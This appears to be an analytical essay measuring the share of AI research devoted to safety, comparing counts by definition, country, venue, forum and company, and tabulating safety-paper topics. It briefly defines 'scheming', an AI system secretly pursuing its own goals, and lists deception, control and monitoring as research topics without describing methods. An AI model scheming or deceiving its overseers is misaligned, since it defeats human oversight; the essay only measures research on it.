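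Keyword searches give quite different estimates. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL family of language conferences. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Its definition of safety is very broad. The search terms include "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk", along with terms for toxic language, fairness, violence, cybersecurity and factual accuracy. Some of these words have other meanings in machine learning. "Risk", for instance, is the technical name for a model's expected error, and "empirical risk minimisation" means fitting a model to its training data. Chalkidis and Søgaard narrowed some of the terms for the conference papers, but there were too many papers to check by hand, and they say they care more about the general trend than the precise numbers.

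The share they found also grew the most slowly, rising by only a third in three years while the number of papers more than tripled. This makes sense because the biggest areas in their results were accuracy and discrimination, which researchers were already working on before chatbots became popular. Including long-established topics makes the share start higher and grow more slowly.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, explainability, and security and safety. At six conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT), the number of such papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest of the four topics in 2025, with 641 papers, up 23% from 2024. The report also calls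 it the fastest-growing, although privacy grew by 33%.

In 2025, about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences were on responsible AI. Stanford HAI describes the proportion as flat since 2019, apart from a drop at AAAI from around 13% to 8% in the last year. This is hard to reconcile with Silva and Oduro, whose safety and ethics papers together rose from 5.1% of the total in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. Stanford HAI's share should be the higher of the two, because responsible AI includes explainability, much of which Silva and Oduro put in a separate class. Vocabulary may explain why it is lower. A list of words that worked well in 2019 would miss papers on jailbreaks and other problems that hardly anybody had named then, and a search that misses more papers every year can make a rising share look flat. A language model that reads the abstract has less trouble with new words, so Silva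 and Oduro's result deserves more weight on the question of growth.

These are the main figures side by side:

| Count | Set of papers | Definition | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI articles in English | Broad | About 2% in 2018–2023 |
| Estimate from ETO's figures | All AI articles in English | Broad | Just under 3% in 2019–2024 |
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences | Narrow | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
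| The Tracker | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 (no NeurIPS) |
| Stanford HAI | AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS | Responsible AI, by keyword | About 8% in 2025 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL conferences | Very broad, by keyword | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |

### Why a broad definition can give a smaller share

The shares differ partly because they cover different years. ETO's 2% is an average over 2018 to 2023, whereas the 6.4% and 8.3% are for 2025 and 2026, after the steepest growth. Silva and Oduro's share is only 3.1% averaged over all six of their years, and 1.8% (900 of 49,130 papers) without 2025. For 2019 to 2024, almost the same period, the estimate from ETO's figures was just under 3%, so the broad definition gives the larger share when similar years are compared.

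ETO's share is still not much larger because of its denominator. At the conferences, the broad share is much larger than the narrow one. In 2022, Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords picked out 9% of papers, while the narrow share was below 1%.

ETO's total of 2 million AI papers is full of applied work from medicine and every other field that has taken up machine learning. If a hospital team trains a neural network to find fractures in X-rays and publishes the result in a radiology journal, ETO counts the article, though the team would never have sent it to NeurIPS and had no particular reason to write about safety. Silva and Oduro's entire collection is 69,290 papers from ten conferences. If all of those papers had been about safety, and no others had been, ETO's method would have put the safety share at about 3.5%.

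Medical articles alone don't explain the gap. Removing all 200,000 of them from the total would raise the estimate only from 2.8% to 3.1%. To reach 8%, we would have to remove about two-thirds of all AI articles while keeping every one about safety.

The right total to divide by depends on the definition of safety. The broad definition includes making the fracture detector reliable, so it is fair to include research on the detector in the total. A fracture detector poses no risk of escaping human control, so including it under the narrow definition makes research on loss of control look more neglected than it is. The large conferences are a better comparison for narrow safety research because researchers publish much of their work on general-purpose models there. None of these studies gives narrow safety research's share of all AI research. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers would be about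 0.1% of ETO's 2 million articles, but that is a minimum because it leaves out every narrow safety paper published elsewhere.

### Differences between countries

ETO assigns an article to every country where one of its authors works. Its figures for 2019 to 2024, with the last column calculated from its separate list of the most-cited articles, are as follows:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Share of the country's articles among the most-cited tenth |
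|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 19% |

The United States published the most safety articles over the six years, but China was catching up quickly. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, American authors published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100. American articles averaged more citations, at 48 to China's 36, but were hardly more likely to be among the most cited. India's output grew the fastest of any country in the table, though from a small base, and its articles averaged 13 citations.

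ETO has repeatedly noted that Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in other parts of AI research. In its latest figures, Chinese authors contributed to 12% of safety articles, 15% of articles on AI in medicine and 19% of those on autonomy. For American authors, the shares were 21%, 21% and 18%. ETO's restriction to English lowers China's share in every subject, but it could explain the difference between subjects only if Chinese safety researchers were unusually likely to publish in Chinese. ETO adds that safety is a small part of AI research in both countries.

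The American share fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over successive editions of ETO's figures, but this can't reflect a real change in research. Thirty per cent of 45,000 articles is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, and the next edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. American output was rising, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have increased the number. ETO announced more accurate data on authors' affiliations in the meantime, which very likely explains the drop. Growth rates within one edition are safer to use than comparisons between editions.

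Stanford HAI's country figures warrant similar caution. American authors contributed to 788 responsible-AI papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while Chinese authors contributed to 322 and then 812. The report calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. But American papers would have had to fall by half in a year when the total rose by 19%, taking the share with an American author from 62% to 26%. ETO's figures show China gaining steadily over several years, which is a more believable pattern. A change in how Stanford HAI matched papers to countries seems at least as likely as a real fall of that size. The United States still has more papers over 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

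The best series of counts for narrowly defined safety research in China comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) over the preceding six months, many of them from 11 research groups. Concordia AI announced a new edition of the report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), that edition counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten.

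Monthly output therefore almost quadrupled in about two years, from 15 papers to 57. Single months are a shaky basis for a trend because researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines, but this rise is too large for deadlines to explain. China produces much more frontier safety research than it did, but the series doesn't include a total for Chinese AI research, so it can't show whether safety's share went up.

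### The share in policy arguments

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) states that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety." The paper uses this estimate as evidence that humanity is spending vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe. It calls for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The 25 co-authors include some of the best-known researchers in AI, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), presented the paper to governments ahead of that month's AI safety summit. In it, the computer scientist and co-author Stuart Russell said that the paper calls for strict regulation instead of voluntary codes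 that the industry writes for itself.

The sentence about publications cites two references but doesn't give a definition of safety, a period or a set of papers. The middle of its range is the 2% that ETO found, so the figure probably comes from ETO's count or a similar one. If so, it uses a broad definition of safety and divides by all AI research in English, including work on fracture detection. Because the paper is about losing control of autonomous AI, a reader could easily take the figure to mean that 1% to 3% of research addresses that danger. That reading would overstate the share. Under a narrow definition, it was lower than 2% even at the large conferences in the years before the paper came out, at 0.7% in 2021 and 2022 and 1.5% in 2023.

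Comparing the 1–3% figure with the demand for a third exaggerates the gap, though, because Bengio and colleagues want the third to cover much more than narrow safety research. Their list includes robustness, interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, and methods to reduce bias and represent the values of different populations. The closest match in Silva and Oduro's data is safety and ethics combined, which made up 12.4% of papers in 2025, before adding any work on reliability. Reaching a third from 12.4% would take less than a threefold increase, compared with an increase of 11 to 33 times from 1–3%.

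The comparison is also between a share of papers and a share of spending, and the first is a poor guide to the second. Suppose that a company spends $1 billion on developing its next model and $20 million on safety research. It publishes ten papers on safety and keeps the details of the model secret. Safety then accounts for all of its papers but only about 2% of its spending. Another company might spend the same $20 million on staff who monitor its products for misuse and publish nothing, which would leave no papers from which to calculate a share. Bengio and colleagues addressed their demand partly to companies, whose research is often private, so the share of papers is least informative about the company budgets they want to change.

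Concordia AI's monthly count of safety papers from China rose by more than half between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet Nick Corvino, who wrote about the country's safety researchers for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the independent ones as having "basically no money". The number of papers can grow despite this because most of the leading groups are at universities, which pay their researchers anyway. EconoTimes points out that the available figures on Chinese donations don't separate out AI safety.

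Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. Weighting by citations corrects for this a little. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety's 2% of articles received about 3.5% of the citations. But citations measure how much attention research attracts, not how much labour or computing power went into it.

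If 2% of research is about safety, the other 98% includes mathematical theory, linguistic analysis, datasets and applications in science and medicine, as well as work that makes AI more capable. Measuring how much more capabilities research there is than safety research would require counting capabilities papers too, and deciding how to treat papers that belong to both. Bengio and colleagues need only the weaker claim that safety gets much less attention than all other research combined. That claim holds under every definition here, since even Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords leave 88% of papers outside the safety category.

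How much the share matters depends on whether safety research has to keep pace with capabilities. If making AI safe takes a fixed amount of research, however much other AI research is done, the number of papers matters more, and it grew 38-fold in five years at the large conferences. The share is the better measure if each advance in capability creates new dangers to study. Bengio and colleagues lean towards this second view. They argue that the technical problems are unlikely to go away by themselves as systems improve, and that more computing power won't solve them the way it has solved problems of capability. Their argument supports spending more on safety, but it doesn't show that a third is the right amount. They justify that fraction only by saying that it would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities.

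Whether the "1 to 3%" figure still holds depends on which research is counted. Across all English-language AI research up to 2024, the share is still within that range, near the top, under a broad definition of safety research. At the large conferences, the share had passed 3% even under a narrow definition by the year *Science* published the figure.

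## Where safety research is published

Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences, seven mainstream and three small ones devoted to AI ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They found 97.1% of their 2,182 safety papers at the mainstream venues and only 63 at the ethics venues. About a third of ethics papers appeared at the ethics venues, and the share fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

The 97.1% is less striking once we allow for the size of the venues. The mainstream conferences published 97.5% of all the papers in the collection, so if safety papers had landed at the ten conferences at random, about 54 of them would have gone to the ethics venues. The counts below follow from the published totals and percentages, and the percentages in brackets are shares of all papers in the same row:

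| | All papers | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mainstream venues | 67,582 | 2,119 (3.1%) | 2,781 (4.1%) |
| Three ethics venues | 1,708 | 63 (3.7%) | 1,445 (84.6%) |

Safety papers made up a slightly larger share of papers at the ethics venues than at the mainstream venues. The collection includes conferences where ethics research fills most of the programme, but none where safety research does. Safety researchers who want to publish at a conference mostly have to satisfy reviewers who work on machine learning in general, and they increasingly do. The mainstream venues accepted 1,255 safety papers in 2025, whereas all ten conferences together had 34 in 2020. In that sense peer-reviewed safety research has entered the mainstream, although some reviewers may have seen papers on the inner workings of language models as ordinary machine learning.

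The 97.1% figure doesn't measure how much safety research is published outside mainstream venues, because Silva and Oduro collected only conference papers. If researchers had published another 2,182 pieces of safety research on websites and at workshops, the mainstream venues' share of the total would be 49%, but Silva and Oduro would still have found 97.1%.

They also left out the same conferences' workshop papers, papers in the Findings volumes (where the language conferences publish sound papers that didn't make the main programme) and papers from the datasets and benchmarks tracks. The last omission could matter a good deal for safety research, since researchers tend to submit work such as a new set of jailbreak prompts for testing chatbots to a benchmarks track.

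### Preprints, specialised meetings and forums

Preprints are the hardest outside channel to count separately, because so many conference papers are also on arXiv. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their study to avoid counting the same paper twice and because preprints are not peer reviewed. They also left them out because finding the relevant ones would in practice mean following links from one author to another, which would bias a study of those links.

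A few specialised meetings offer peer review and suit safety research better than the big conferences do. SaTML covers secure and trustworthy machine learning, and Roytburg and Miller count it as a specialised venue alongside FAccT and AIES. Their paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. SaTML and IASEAI both cover more than safety, and Silva and Oduro's collection includes neither.

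Much of the discussion among alignment researchers happens on two websites. LessWrong is a public forum run by and for rationalists, a community interested in reasoning well. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot that opened in 2018, is much harder to join. According to Transformer, a job in the field isn't enough, and new authors have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

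The Alignment Forum's founders wrote in their 2018 announcement, quoted by Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a website because they thought it could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review, through public comments.

### The safety community's own institutions

The most detailed account of these institutions comes from Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, who began studying them in spring 2022. They released a working paper, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, in 2023, and later a journal version, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's introduction, as quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argues that a small group of rich industrialists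 constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. On that view, moving safety research into the mainstream would not free it from outside influence.

*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) starts with the research, fellowships and organisations that AI safety funders were paying for. It describes a tightly networked set of communities with four main activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions worth up to $1 million. A student might read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, join the discussion on a forum, get advice from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and take a job in alignment at OpenAI, all without needing to write a conference paper.

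Forecasting is the clearest case where the safety community's standards of evidence differ from a conference's. Organisations pay professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. Ahmed reports that if a model reaches the score earlier than predicted, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than safety work can follow, and so as a reason to fund more safety research. One missed forecast could simply mean that the forecaster was bad. A long run of misses in the same direction would be harder to dismiss, but it would still be evidence about the speed of progress, not about whether any particular safety method works, which is what a conference reviewer would want to know.

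The study starts from funders, which favours insiders, as starting from safety organisations did in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It therefore probably describes the most closely connected part of the field. Ahmed acknowledges that a growing number of people come to AI safety with no ties to effective altruism or related movements, but argues that they still have to pass through institutions these movements shaped.

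That claim has become harder to defend. The ten conferences published 160 safety papers in the year Ahmed wrote and eight times as many two years later, and researchers can submit to NeurIPS without a fellowship or a forum account. A commenter on Ahmed's essay expected newcomers from fields such as computer security to outnumber established safety researchers fairly soon. The conference figures fit this prediction, though paper counts alone can't confirm it. The influence may also have spread through the conferences themselves. Ahmed's team noticed that the prize competitions were increasingly held at academic computer science conferences, as part of an effort to bring safety into the mainstream.

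### Forum posts and papers compared

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared what alignment researchers posted on the Alignment Forum with what they posted on arXiv. The dataset contained 2,138 forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, along with blogs, newsletters, books and transcripts of talks. The study was finished before ChatGPT came out, so its results describe an earlier and much smaller field.

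Silva and Oduro found only 160 safety papers at the ten conferences they studied from 2020 to 2022. The exact ratio of forum posts to papers means little, because the two studies define the field differently, some of the posts are older than 2020, and a post can be only a few paragraphs long. But most of what alignment researchers were writing at the time probably did not appear at these conferences.

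Kirchner and colleagues had a language model convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar items into five clusters. Theoretical work, including the conceptual foundations of alignment, the study of human values, and AI governance, tended to appear on the forum. Applied work tended to appear on arXiv and covered systems that act in an environment as well as tools such as language models. Forum posts usually had one author and almost never more than four, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. This difference is partly because the forum didn't let all its users list co-authors until 2019.

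The gap in theory seems to have lasted. The cluster on foundations contained 988 items by 2022. Silva and Oduro found 37 papers on agent foundations, the closest category in their scheme, in six years of conference papers up to 2025. The conferences therefore under-represent theory in particular, so their papers are not a representative sample of safety research.

In Kirchner and colleagues' expanded count, alignment research on arXiv appeared to be growing as fast as the forum. Their first count had shown a sharp drop in alignment papers on arXiv after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They had built that arXiv set by extending someone else's 2020 collection by hand, and they suspected that they had missed newer papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers from other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited, then ran it on arXiv's AI section, which added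 4,621 papers.

The classifier wasn't very accurate. Given one alignment paper and one of the cited papers, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the 4,621 additions may well be false positives, so the new growth rate isn't very reliable. The original drop is even less reliable, because a hand-made list that stops being updated will always undercount recent papers.

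The classifier's modest score at separating alignment papers from the machine learning papers they cite implies that the two are fairly similar in language and subject. The 707 alignment papers cited 1,679 other arXiv papers, so their authors were reading outside their own field. Kirchner and colleagues did not check whether those outside papers also cited alignment research.

Nobody seems to have counted how often conference papers and forum posts cite each other, though it does happen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites arXiv papers alongside Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts from 2019 onwards, a short forum post from April 2026 and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. But researchers who write about automating alignment are among the people most likely to read the forum. A better test would be to check whether jailbreak papers by university groups with no connection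 to the forum cite it.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and the 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a version of the language model Gemini to estimate, from each title, the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

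The share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023, and that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI on current output alone might rank them equally.

This conclusion is shaky, as readers of Finke's cross-posted version soon pointed out. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not collected. Suppose a company publishes 10 safety posts and 10 others on its main blog one year. The next year it publishes 20 safety posts but puts 15 of them on a new site, and it publishes 15 posts about other subjects on the main blog. The main blog's safety share falls from 50% to 25%, even though the company published twice as many safety posts. A similar shift may explain at least part of the decline in Anthropic's safety share.

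The post counts are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, even at the fairly lenient 90% level.

Finke recognised that DeepMind is difficult to compare with the other two, because an index of papers is not the same as a selection of blog posts. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. Another reader raised a more basic objection, that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models but often publish safety research. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to come out within about six months. If the reader is right, the published share overstates how much of each company's research is about safety, and the size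 of the error depends on how secretive the company is.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a much larger collection of papers and used abstracts as well as titles. They gathered papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify research on "safety and reliability", a broad category that covers technical and policy work on reducing harm from AI or making models more dependable. They report that 1,178 of the 9,439 papers (12.5%) fell into this category.

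The total is puzzling. Their breakdown gives 6,104 papers from universities and 2,157 from companies, which makes 8,261. We get 9,439 only by adding the 1,178 safety papers on top. Either the breakdown leaves out the safety papers, or it includes them and the total counts them twice, in which case the share is 14.3%. Fortunately, the comparison between companies and universities comes out much the same whichever is true:

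| Safety and reliability share | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| If the breakdown leaves out safety papers | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| If the breakdown includes them | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| Strauss and colleagues' figure, adjusted for authorship | 16% | 12% |

The last row divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The safety share is roughly a third higher at the companies in every version of the calculation.

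The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies (795 to 383), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all their generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper, compared with 22 for the universities.

Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a company that used to publish 100 papers, 16 of them on safety, withholds 20 of its capabilities papers, its safety share rises from 16% to 20% without anyone doing more safety research. The count also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models and in which they describe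 many of their safety tests.

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about products already in use. They searched for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few similar subjects, and found that these made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The true shares are probably higher, because the medical search terms they list are hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, and a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients might not have matched. Their explanation for the gap is still plausible. They say that companies have little incentive to publish what goes wrong with their systems, and that outside researchers, who do have that incentive, can't get the companies' records of how people use them.

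### Publishing without peer review

The usual argument for publishing outside peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." NeurIPS took nearly five months from deadline to decision in 2026. But speed is mainly a reason to post a preprint, and an author can still submit the same paper to a conference.

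Writing the paper also takes time, which is a stronger argument against doing it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to write papers. If that forecast is right, a blog post with the main result and a link to the code may be the better choice for that person.

Outsiders usually can't experiment on a model before its release, and conference reviewers couldn't repeat experiments done on it. If the developer's own staff publish their tests when the model comes out, people at least learn about its faults while they are using it. But working at a company doesn't guarantee access, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do.

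Companies also review their own research before it is published, and unlike most peer reviewers, they have a financial interest in its conclusions. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be approved. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

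Conference reviewers can be careless. Reviewing is unpaid and compulsory for many authors, and enough reviewers now leave the work to ChatGPT that ICML has added a statement condemning the practice. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, itself a forum post, says that deep feedback is very hard to get on the forum or on arXiv. Both accounts could be true if popular posts get many comments and difficult ones get none. Conferences assign reviewers to every eligible submission, whether or not it attracts interest.

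Weak checking matters more when most of the readers already agree. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They warn that a small, close-knit group worried about rogue AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as evidence of it. Reviewers from outside that group would be more likely to ask for a control experiment. However, conference review does not reliably correct for shared enthusiasm, because machine learning researchers follow fashions too.

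Publishing outside mainstream venues also limits who reads the work and what its authors read. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, ignore those venues and so reinvent existing methods. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia usually gave him three reasons for not publishing at machine learning venues. They were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the third reason has much to do with speed, and the first is a poor one if the aim is to influence how thousands of other people build AI.

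Theory in particular stays on the forums because suitable reviewers are hard to find. The reasons above don't explain it, since theory needs no access to unreleased models and a proof is still valid after a five-month review. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gives *Logical Induction* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, two influential theoretical works on alignment, as examples of research that is hard to get into traditional venues. The post also argues that even when a big conference accepts a paper, the conference's reviewers are unlikely to concentrate on what matters for alignment.

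Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are trying to fill this gap with a new peer-reviewed journal, which they announced in *An Alignment Journal*. The journal will begin with foundational research that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on a popular benchmark. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish each accepted paper with a short guide in which the reviewers explain who should read the paper and what its weaknesses are. Their advisers include researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Riedel and MacKinlay admit that the journal could fail by becoming another bottleneck where people chase status, and they have promised to publish its turnaround times.

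## What the safety papers study

Most safety papers at the large conferences are about looking inside models, probing them for bad behaviour or training them to behave well. Silva and Oduro had a language model give each of their 2,182 safety papers one main topic from a list of 19. The Tracker's creators did much the same for 2,328 papers with a list of 17. The two totals are close enough to compare the counts directly:

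| Topic | What researchers study | Silva and Oduro | The Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | Harmful or unintended behaviour, found by deliberately probing a model | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | Training that shapes a model's behaviour to match human intentions or values | 398 | 457 |
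| Adversarial robustness | Keeping a model working properly when its inputs are hostile | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 113 | 164 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Tests for harmful, biased or unfair outputs | 91 | no such topic |
| Agent foundations | The theory of systems that pursue goals | 37 | 27 |
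| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for highly capable AI | 21 | 26 |
| Multi-agent safety | Dangers that arise when several AI systems interact | 19 | 45 |
| Monitoring | Watching a running system for signs of trouble | 18 | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | AI that misleads people or secretly pursues its own goals | 14 | 34 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Checks on a system by outsiders | 13 | no such topic |
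| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could do serious harm, for example in a cyberattack | 11 | 55 |
| Strategy and forecasting | When advanced AI might arrive and how to prepare | 6 | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it | 3 | 5 |
| Control | Preventing serious harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | AI that could help someone make a biological weapon | 1 | 3 |
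| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that people could harm | 1 | 2 |

Papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's set and 60% of the Tracker's. Papers on four topics that deal directly with catastrophe (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk) make up 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's set (28 papers) and 4.3% of the Tracker's (101 papers).

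### Why the two breakdowns differ

The largest differences between the two sets come mostly from how papers were labeled. Silva and Oduro's set has far more papers on red-teaming than the Tracker and far fewer on adversarial robustness, but the two topics together make up 25% of each set (549 papers in one and 584 in the other). A paper that finds a weakness in a chatbot and then proposes a fix could go under either heading.

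The gap in the catastrophic topics is harder to explain. The years covered probably account for part of it. The Tracker includes 999 papers from 2026, which Silva and Oduro left out, and its creators say that dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring grew from essentially nothing. But if the four topics made up 1.3% of the Tracker's papers before 2026, as they do in Silva and Oduro's set, that would be about 17 papers. The other 84 would all have to come from 2026 and would make up more than 8% of that year's safety papers. A jump that large in one year is possible, but I doubt it explains the whole gap.

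The lists of topics also differ. Silva and Oduro's list has two topics that the Tracker's lacks, general tests of harmful outputs and outside audits, and they put 104 papers in those two. The Tracker's model had to classify such papers under other topics. Dangerous-capability evaluations would be a natural place for some of them, and that topic accounts for 44 of the 73 extra papers.

Nobody has measured how reliable these small counts are. When Silva and Oduro had a second model label a sample of papers, the two models agreed on the topic group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83, which is very good. However, Silva and Oduro sorted the 19 safety topics into seven groups and put all four catastrophic topics in the same group as safeguards and harm evaluations, so the models could agree perfectly on the group while disagreeing about which papers are on scheming. If 2% of the other 2,154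 papers really belonged to one of the four topics, the count would rise from 28 to 71, which is still only about 3% of the total.

### How the mix changed from 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro describe a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. In their data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%. Three other groups, covering red-teaming, robustness, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations, together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1%.

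Those percentages are shares of a total that grew 38-fold, so a falling share doesn't mean that people stopped doing the work. Converting them back into numbers of papers gives a rather different picture:

| Type of research | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Per 10,000 accepted papers, 2020 | Per 10,000 accepted papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | 19 | about 417 | 27 | 207 |
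| Attacking, constraining or testing models | 6 | about 770 | 9 | 382 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | about 8 | 9 | 4 |

Interpretability grew substantially during these years, both in number of papers and as a share of everything the conferences accepted. Its share of safety papers fell only because work on attacking and constraining models grew even faster. Agent foundations has stayed at roughly six papers a year, although Silva and Oduro say it "almost disappeared". It was always a small subject at the conferences, and it looked larger in 2020 because there were only 34 safety papers that year, so each one accounted for about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for such small years as unstable.

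They attribute the growth in red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the arrival of chat models. This is surely part of the explanation, since researchers had little reason to study how chatbots refuse requests before then. But their criteria for what counts also lower the starting figure by excluding attacks on image classifiers, the usual target in 2020.

The Tracker's early years suggest that this boundary matters a great deal. Adversarial robustness was the Tracker's largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. In the first study, interpretability instead started out dominant and lost ground. We can't say which is right without checking the early papers one by one, which is feasible because there are few of them. Until someone does, the trend before 2023 is too uncertain to support any argument about where the field is heading. Both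 studies show work on language models growing since 2023.

### The topics under a broad definition

Under a broader definition of safety that includes social bias, fairness would be the largest topic. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 ethics papers on fairness and discrimination, more than twice the number of papers on interpretability. Adding these to the 2,182 safety papers would give fairness 45% of the new total and reduce interpretability to 19% and the catastrophic topics to 0.7%.

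Chalkidis and Søgaard found something similar with their keyword search of the main machine learning and language conferences from 2022 to 2025. The two leading areas were information hazards, which mainly means false or made-up statements, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use came third and harmful or inappropriate content fourth, both well behind. False information also came first in their search of papers at FAccT, where one might expect discrimination to dominate.

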